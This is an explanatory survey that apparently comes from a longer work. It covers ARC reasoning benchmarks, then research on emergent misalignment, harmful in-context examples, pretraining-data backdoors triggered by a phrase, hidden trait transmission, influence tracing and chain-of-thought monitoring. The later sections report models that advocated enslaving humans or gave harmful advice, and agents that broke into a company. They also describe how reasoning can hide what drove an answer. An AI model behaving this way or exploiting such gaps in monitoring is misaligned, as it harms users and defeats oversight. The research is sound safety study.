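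## ARC puzzles, which give a few worked examples each

A puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of a few coloured grids, each shown before and after some change, and one more grid that the solver must change in the same way. The software engineer François Chollet published the first set in 2019. ARC is unusually useful for comparing approaches because people have tried hand-written search programs, tiny networks and the largest commercial models on it.

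### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to judging AI by its skill at single tasks such as board games, since developers can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is roughly

intelligence = average over many tasks of *G* / (*P* + *E*)

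*G* is the generalisation difficulty, which is high when the simplest rule that fits the training examples isn't enough for the new cases. *P* is how much of the solution the system had before it started, and *E* is how much relevant information it received while learning. Chollet bases all three on the length of the shortest program that would perform the task. No general method can find that length, so nobody can use the formula to score a real system.

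ARC is a practical substitute. Chollet tried to hold *P* constant by using only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is, how to count, and simple geometry. He kept *E* small by giving only a few examples of each rule. A high score indicates intelligence in his sense only if the solver hasn't practised on thousands of similar puzzles. If it has, *E* is large, and the score doesn't show this.

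### A puzzle with nine cells

ARC grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, discuss one of the smallest puzzles, in which every grid is 3 by 3 and has one grey cell in each row. An example looks like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | black, black, grey | green, green, green |
| Middle row | black, grey, black | yellow, yellow, yellow |
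| Bottom row | grey, black, black | red, red, red |

Each row ends up in a single colour, and the solver has to work out what determines it. With only this example, the rule could be that the top row always turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red. A second example might have its grey cells on the left, in the middle and on the left again, with rows that turn red, yellow and red. This rules out the row's height, because the top row is now red. Both examples fit a rule based on the grey cell's position, in which left means red, middle means yellow and right means green. If the test grid has its grey cells in the middle, on the right and on the left, the answer is a yellow row, a green row and a red row.

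As with letter strings, the examples never fully determine the rule. One program that people use to generate more examples of this puzzle also makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. This rule fits the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to think of it.

### Searching for a program

Program synthesis means searching for a short program that reproduces the given examples, then running it on the new input. For the puzzle above, such a program could find the column of the grey cell in each row, look up a colour for that column and fill the row with that colour.

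The search combines operations such as "mirror the grid" or "fill a row" from a hand-written library, and rejects every combination that gets an example wrong. This is difficult because there are so many combinations. A library of 100 operations allows a million sequences of three steps and ten billion sequences of five.

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, searched for a program that would solve each puzzle by combining operations its developers had written by hand. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it solved about 20 per cent of the hidden test puzzles, and similar systems dominated for the next three years. It needed no training data beyond the puzzle's own examples. A person can read the programs it finds, and can see that the system will fail on puzzles that need an operation nobody has written. Later systems use a neural network or a language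 model to suggest which programs to try first. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) describe some of these in *ConceptARC at Scale*.

### Training on the puzzle's own examples

Neural networks did poorly on ARC until 2024, when several teams began to use test-time training. They took a language model already trained on text and many ARC-like puzzles, and trained it a little more on each test puzzle's worked examples before asking for the answer. Unlike in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged, this gives the model slightly different weights for each puzzle.

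Three examples are too few to train on directly, so the teams generated more from them. Rotating or reflecting every grid in a puzzle, or exchanging colours throughout, gives a new puzzle of the same kind. The grey-cell puzzle uses five of the ten colours, so exchanging colours alone produces 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6, or 30,240, versions. A team can also hide one example and train the model to predict it from the others, which is the same task as the test.

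The best competition score with this method in 2024 was 53.5 per cent. The foundation then released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and renamed the original ARC-AGI-1. People average about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the old set and about 300 seconds on one from the new set. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, using a model with 4 billion weights, artificially generated puzzles and test-time training. ARC Prize puts the cost at $0.20 per puzzle.

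### Three very small networks

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu presented in 2025, uses no pretraining. It has only 76,000 weights, starts from random ones for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It solved about 20 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on one consumer graphics card.

CompressARC looks for the shortest description of all the grids in a puzzle, roughly by minimising

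bits needed to describe the pattern + bits needed to correct the remaining errors

A 3 by 3 grid in ten colours takes about 30 bits to write out cell by cell (9 × log₂ 10), so three finished grids take about 90. Someone who knows that the grey cell decides the colour needs about 10 bits to name the three colours, plus the bits needed to state the rule, and can then fill in every later grid with no further bits. Finding the rule is therefore useful even to a system built only to save bits, and the answer to the test is the grid that fits the shortest description.

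The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the company Sapient Intelligence released in mid-2025, attracted more attention. It has 27 million weights and combines a slow module with a fast one, which its developers compared to the brain. The company trained it on roughly a thousand puzzles, each in many altered versions, and reported a score of about 40 per cent on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. When ARC Prize tested the model on puzzles the developers hadn't seen, it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, at about $1.50 per puzzle, and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

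ARC Prize then changed parts of the model to see what drove its performance. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of the model's score, so the two modules contributed little. An outer loop, in which the model repeatedly revises its own answer, contributed much more. The model solved 41 per cent of the evaluation puzzles after full training, and still solved 31 per cent when ARC Prize trained it only on those puzzles' worked examples. Learning from other puzzles therefore contributed relatively little, and the model was in effect mostly doing test-time training.

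Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from October 2025, keeps the repeated revision but drops the two modules. It has 7 million weights and passes the grid repeatedly through the same two layers. She reported that it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. These results are impressive for networks of this size, but none of the three produces a rule that a person can read, and all need a separate round of training for the puzzles they are about to solve.

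### Reasoning models

Large language models that answer immediately are bad at ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this was still true of the latest ones in March 2026, even on the original set. Scores rose when companies trained models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of a set of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a low-compute setting and 88 per cent at a high-compute one. People averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set.

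ARC-AGI-2 held out a little longer.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | ARC Prize |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia's competition entry | 24% | ARC Prize |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | OpenAI |

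Unlike the commercial models, the Nvidia entry ran under the competition's tight computing limits. Gemini 3 Deep Think cost about $14 per puzzle, about 70 times as much as the Nvidia entry. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of methods, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand.

These models also search, in a sense. They write down a possible rule, check it against the examples, and try another if it fails, much as the 2020 program did with its library of operations. But they have learned in training which rules are worth trying, so their developers don't need to give them a list of operations.

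### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, the solver gets no worked examples. It plays a simple game on a 64 by 64 grid by pressing a few keys and clicking cells, and has to discover by trial what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and people solved all the games.

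The score depends on how many actions the solver takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25 per cent and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. A system that scores 60 per cent may therefore have solved more than 60 per cent of the levels but used more actions than a person would.

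At the release, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent by the foundation's revised figures (first reported as 0.37). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent by July, and Claude Opus 5 soon reached 30.2 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

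| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra did far better with no extra reasoning effort and its earlier work preserved than with maximum effort and only its notes. Most of its losses on the standard harness therefore seem to occur because it no longer has access to what it had already worked out.

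The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.2. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness. The higher figure seems fairer for a comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings that are open to every customer, as long as nobody designed them for the benchmark.

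Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. That median covers only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat. So a model trained on vast data needed fewer examples of each new game than people did.

Astra's notes are surprisingly easy to follow. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record details such as the turn number, the player's coordinates and the direction the player was facing. The setup with the Provider Adapter scores better, but the reasoning it preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

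### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state their rule along with their answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler problems built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside", and compared the models' rules with those people had given in an earlier study.

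In one problem, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. A person wrote that rule, but Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the colours that occur least often, sorting them by their code numbers and taking the second smallest. The code numbers are arbitrary labels used to give the grids to a language model as text, but Claude's rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer.

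The team sorted the rules by hand. With text input and programming tools, o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right, slightly above the human average of 73 per cent. However, about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The figure was also about 27 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 19 per cent for Claude.

The human figure should be treated with caution because around 19 per cent of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and because people saw pictures while the models received numbers. Someone given only a table of digits might also look for patterns in the digits. A stated rule isn't necessarily the one a model used, though in over 90 per cent of the cases the team checked, the grid followed from the rule.

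When the models received pictures instead, accuracy fell sharply, and o3 got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right even with tools. Yet it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the problems. A score can therefore also understate a model's ability to find rules, if the model misreads the grid or makes mistakes in drawing the answer.

The same team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as @ and #, which left the puzzles themselves unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77.2 to 63.2 per cent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23 per cent to about 15. The drop resembles the one GPT models showed on letter strings with an altered alphabet, and suggests that training had made the model partly dependent on the usual digits. It still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so familiarity with the digits explains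 only part of its success.

### Using a rule in five ways

Someone who understands the grey-cell puzzle can use its rule for more than filling in the test grid. In Beger, Yi and Mitchell's PotARCin benchmark, models write a program for a puzzle's rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

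Five models from early 2026 solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest in the ordinary way but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5. No model passed all five tests on more than 8 per cent of the 50 new puzzles the researchers wrote.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passes each test 80 per cent of the time would pass all five only 33 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. The judging test is also strict, because by the same calculation a model that judges 95 per cent of the pairs correctly would get all five right only 77 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran most of the models at low effort, and no comparable group of people took the five tests, so nobody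 knows how far people's scores would drop.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell think their strongest evidence is that models give contradictory responses. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test on the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, its answer agreed with its program only 21.1 per cent of the time. Low agreement is expected, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, and the model took each test in a separate conversation, without its program in view. The result does show that many of the failures came from applying a rule badly rather than from being unable to find it.

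Mondorf and colleagues tested consistency more directly in November 2026. They wrote a program to generate 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles and gave models three worked examples and ten test grids for each. The best freely downloadable model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

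If the model could apply each rule either perfectly or not at all, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63 per cent of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63.5 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would have done so in about 1 per cent (0.635¹⁰). The real figure is in between, so the model probably had many rules partly right, or had them right but made slips. Either way, on the usual ARC test, which has only one or two grids per puzzle, it would have received credit for many rules that it couldn't apply reliably.

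The researchers also recorded Qwen's activations after the third example and checked which puzzles produced similar ones. In the middle layers, two puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar activations than two that needed different operations in 73.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity reduced this only to 71.6 per cent. The model apparently represents what has to be done to the objects and not just what the grids look like, but the researchers didn't test whether it uses this information to produce its answer.

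None of these tests covers the strongest models, such as Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* names as the latest frontier model. The successor's rules may well be closer to people's, but a higher score alone wouldn't show that.

### How much practice went into the scores?

Models trained at large scale are now clearly more accurate than methods that start with little or no data. No small system has come near 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Whether the large models also learn more efficiently, as Chollet's definition requires, depends on how much they had already trained on similar puzzles.

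The ARC Prize Foundation believes that the models had practised a lot on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The hidden test puzzles then contain few surprises, even if the model has never seen them. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These are the standard ARC colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

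This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, which is widely available online, but not that it had trained on millions of artificial puzzles. *PotARCin* notes that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles too. The developers of the small systems also used public puzzles and added other training material. Nvidia's team generated artificial puzzles for its entry, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model trained on the worked examples of its own test. Only CompressARC and the early search programs solved a puzzle from its own examples without training on others.

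ARC-AGI-3 was meant to make practice less useful. Its designers compared the games with one another and rejected pairs that a single short program could solve. In an early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game that people had built a harness for, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. But the format has been public since the release, so companies can build similar games for practice.

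The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a hint that this may have happened. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness is a single private benchmark and can't show what Anthropic trained on. Astra's much larger lead is also hard to explain by practice alone, unless the hidden games are far more alike than their designers intended.

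Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles allow a rare comparison in which the number of examples is known. The researchers trained an 18-million-weight network from scratch on three worked examples from each of 1,600 puzzles. It got 17.6 per cent of the test grids right, and the Tiny Recursive Model got 7.4 per cent. Neither had the altered copies of puzzles that usually help such networks. With 24 examples per puzzle, the 18-million-weight network got 77.4 per cent of the grids right and solved all ten grids in 58.3 per cent of the puzzles. This was better than every large model in the study, but those models had only three examples per puzzle.

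So 21 extra examples per puzzle helped a tiny network more than Qwen's training data helped Qwen. With three examples per puzzle, Qwen did much better than the tiny network because it already knew a great deal about grids, objects and rules. We can't tell how efficiently Qwen learned without knowing how many ARC-like puzzles contributed to that knowledge. The companies behind the leading commercial models haven't published that number for their own models.

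## How a few examples can change a large language model's behaviour

A few examples can also teach a system something nobody wanted it to learn. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. They first reported this effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour goes against what its developers and users intend.

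### From insecure code to harmful advice

The training set consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to rate the answers for harm. In some answers the model claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

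Training on secure code didn't have a similar effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. In another control, the model learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. This didn't cause broad misalignment either. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by an answer matters as well as its content, since giving someone insecure code implies ill will unless they asked for it.

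Six thousand examples is very little next to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but even a few hundred can be enough to change a model's behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5 per cent of the examples, or 295, had roughly the same effect.

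### A character from the pretraining data

Pretraining text contains the words of many kinds of people, including cruel and dishonest ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model learns to represent such characters in pretraining, and that harmful fine-tuning strengthens these representations.

The team, from OpenAI, looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations *h* as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

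*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each direction *d* is called a feature, and *a* measures how active it is. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features, but only a few are active at a time, which makes it easier to work out what each one represents.

The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. They tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models give fewer of them.

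According to this explanation, training can make a model more likely to write insecure code either by teaching it only that behaviour or by making it more likely to act as a character who would write such code. In the second case, the model's answers about politics or money change too, because the character also has other habits.

Two later studies support the idea that the character comes from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. A search of a million web documents for the likely origin of these features repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the character's representation before any harmful fine-tuning, so it can't be just a by-product of that training.

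Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further away. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. The link for a single prompt is probably weaker, because they averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the strongest correlation. When they simply instructed a model to be evil, distance made no difference.

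Their other experiments are also evidence against a single switch for misalignment. Presenting the same bad content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment it caused. In one model, the direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the direction found after training on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its answers worse.

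The two explanations are partly compatible. A model could represent a malicious character that becomes more active when a question resembles the harmful training data. Betley and colleagues had also noticed that misalignment was stronger when their questions were formatted more like the training examples. But Li and colleagues' results make it unlikely that one feature or direction explains every case.

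### Reversing the effect and preventing it

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the damage with very little data. They took the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure answers and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples (200 according to a table in the same paper), only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

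The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health data apparently suppressed the broad effect without fully removing the tendency that had caused it. In a wider set of tests, some harmful behaviours had not returned to their original level even after 180 training steps.

Developers can avoid some of this misalignment by checking the data first. In sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 per cent bad data, before the tests found any misaligned answers, so it might work as an early warning.

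Prevention is harder when developers need the narrow behaviour itself, for example to build a model that tests other systems' security. Paulo and colleagues summarise several attempts. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model could learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned if training penalised it more the further its output probabilities moved from the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared this penalty with other methods, such as mixing in selected safe examples, and found that no method fully preserved the narrow behaviour while preventing broad misalignment. Inoculation prompting builds on the teaching control by telling the model during training that the user wants the bad behaviour.

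Another approach is to remove some of the weights involved in harmful answers. In examples from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a pruned model gave much better answers than an unpruned one after both had narrow harmful training. Pruning can damage useful abilities, so the study compared the pruned model's general test scores with those of a model with random weights of similar size removed.

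### Eight examples in the prompt

Harmful examples can have a similar effect through in-context learning, with no change to the weights. A referee's summary in Nature's *Peer Review File* suggests that the original experiments did not find this effect, but Afonin and colleagues later did. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) then tested what determines whether it occurs.

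Researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about either money or extreme sports, followed by a question from a set of 64. In one version, the harmful answers appeared as the assistant's earlier replies. In the other, the same text appeared as documents to consult. The first version produced 30.0 percentage points more misaligned answers for money and 31.6 points more for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1 per cent. For instance, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support in the first version. In the second, it recommended gradually learning the language and meeting people.

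Telling the model to continue in the same style had a large effect even with documents. In one test with the money advice, it raised the rate from 0 to 68 per cent. The instruction had no harmful effect when the documents contained safe advice. So on Gemini, harmful text mattered mainly when the prompt presented it as behaviour to imitate.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect in Grok 4.1 and none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The effect in Gemini was strongest with two to eight examples, because the model refused more often when prompts were longer. In four tests, a system message (an instruction with higher priority than the user's) that marked the text as untrusted evidence reduced the rate from between 40 and 56 per cent to zero. Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat this message, so it may not work against a determined attacker.

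### Planting documents in pretraining data

Someone who can't choose a model's fine-tuning data or write its prompts may still be able to put text on the public web, where companies collect pretraining data. In a poisoning attack, this text teaches the model something harmful, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it, much as ordinary games had not revealed KataGo's weakness.

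Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, and some of the smaller ones trained on half or double the usual amount.

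The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of each token given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

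One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, even though the largest models had processed over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one.

Fine-tuning experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 gave a similar result for a more dangerous backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests. For Llama, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

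This seems to conflict with the results from mixing good and bad advice, where the good examples apparently protected the model. Paulo and colleagues' 295 bad examples were enough to cause misalignment on their own, but 300 wrong health answers in a set of 6,000 produced no measurable misalignment in GPT-4o. The models and subjects differed, so this is only a rough comparison. A possible explanation is that correct health advice directly contradicts wrong health advice, whereas clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase and so do little to weaken the model's response to it.

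The pretraining result covers a simple, low-stakes behaviour in fairly small models. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor, and they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. The study is good evidence against measuring the risk by the percentage of the data that is poisoned, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial model.

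### Removing a bad case from a library

A program that stores separate cases is easier to repair. Suppose someone gives MoralDM the wrong verdict on throwing a restaurant guest onto a bomb. The case could cause wrong answers on other dilemmas in which one person's death is the means of saving several. It shouldn't affect dilemmas in which the death is a side effect, because the consistency check rejects that match. A person could find the bad case in the record of the match and delete it, but would also need to delete any wrong answers the program had already stored based on it.

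A single case has less influence once SAGE merges it into a generalisation, but the result is still readable. In the earlier flow example, all three cases had higher pressure at the source, so that fact had a probability of 1.0. A fourth case with the pressures recorded the wrong way round would lower it to 0.75. A reader could see that the cases disagreed, but would need the original cases to find the wrong one. They could then remove it and rebuild the generalisation, which takes little computation because SAGE processes each example only once.

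A case library may still be easy to poison. One bad case among 999 correct ones would do little harm to the pressure fact, which would still have a probability of 0.999. But SAGE stores unusual examples separately, as it did with the stork, so a bad case with a distinctive detail could stay in memory unmerged, and the program might retrieve it whenever that detail occurred. This would work much like a backdoor, and it might need only one case. The advantage of the library is that people can find and remove the case afterwards.

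Neural networks and programs that retrieve stored cases are also somewhat alike in how widely a bad example affects them. Li and colleagues' results suggest that harmful fine-tuning most affects a network's responses to prompts similar to the fine-tuning examples, somewhat as a retrieved case affects similar problems. However, the effect in a network fades gradually as prompts become less similar, while a case that the program doesn't retrieve has no effect.

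### Tracing an answer to its training examples

A network doesn't keep a list of the examples behind an answer, but researchers can estimate it. Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of example *m* = −∇φ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇ℓₘ

The number φ measures the behaviour, here the tendency to give harmful answers, and ℓₘ is the model's error on example *m*. The symbol ∇ before either number stands for a list of how much that number changes when each weight changes slightly. *H* describes how the error curves as the weights change, and is so large that researchers have to approximate it. An example has a high influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely.

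Paulo and colleagues checked their estimates by deleting a fifth of the bad career advice and training the model again.

| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| none | about 45% |
| a random fifth | about 45% |
| the most influential fifth | about 40% |
| the least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The ranking is clearly informative, since deleting different fifths of the ranked examples had opposite effects, but it is a weak way to repair the model. Deleting 1,180 of the worst examples removed only about a ninth of the misalignment, because the remaining examples had much the same effect. Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why some examples were more influential than others, beyond a moderate link with how wrong and overconfident the advice was. Rankings from other models worked less well, so each model needs its own analysis.

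In a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice, an ordinary harm classifier called WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and more accurately than the influence estimates did. Even so, deleting examples by their influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as deleting them by WildGuard's scores. A classifier also helps only if the bad examples look bad. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in 2026, describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned, although a person reading the remaining sequences would have had no obvious reason to delete them. Influence estimates might detect such examples because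 they don't depend on how the text looks to a reader, but Paulo and colleagues tested them only on advice that WildGuard recognised as unsafe.

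## What each approach offers for safety

Tracing a bad answer to its source helps only after something has gone wrong. Before release, a safety engineer has to find out how a system reaches its answers, whether people can correct it, and whether it will decline questions it can't handle. In some industries the engineer must also prove that certain failures can't happen. Programs that reason by analogy have advantages on most of these points, but only under conditions that many real tasks don't meet.

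### Reading the reasoning

SME draws every candidate inference from its list of matches, so the list is part of the computation. When SME inferred that the Earth was made of something like steel, the match between the Earth and the spring caused the error.

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in what researchers call a chain of thought, seems to offer something similar, on any subject and in ordinary English. The chain of thought can affect the answer because it is part of the model's input when the model writes the answer. But the question is also part of that input, and the model can answer directly from it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such shortcuts, which leave a plausible chain of thought that had little effect on the answer.

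Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often models mention what influenced their answers. The study gave 12 freely downloadable reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. Whenever a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. These rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a simple keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did, so a user who sees only the answer misses most of these acknowledgments.

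An incomplete chain of thought can still reveal misbehaviour. Companies have a second model read it and raise an alarm if necessary. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, if it had been running at the time. Davies and Bearman give five conditions for such monitoring to work:

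- The model has to need written reasoning for difficult tasks.
- People must be able to read the text.
- The text must reflect the actual computation.
- The monitor must recognise harmful behaviour.
- Reading the text must reveal more than watching the model's actions.

Understanding a model's computation and detecting its behaviour are separate problems. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied both in three open models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In a test about security flaws, they found evidence of what the models represented internally and of its influence on the output, but a monitor that had the correct answers did no better than always guessing the most common label. In a test with hints from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the networks failed to isolate a compact mechanism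 behind the change.

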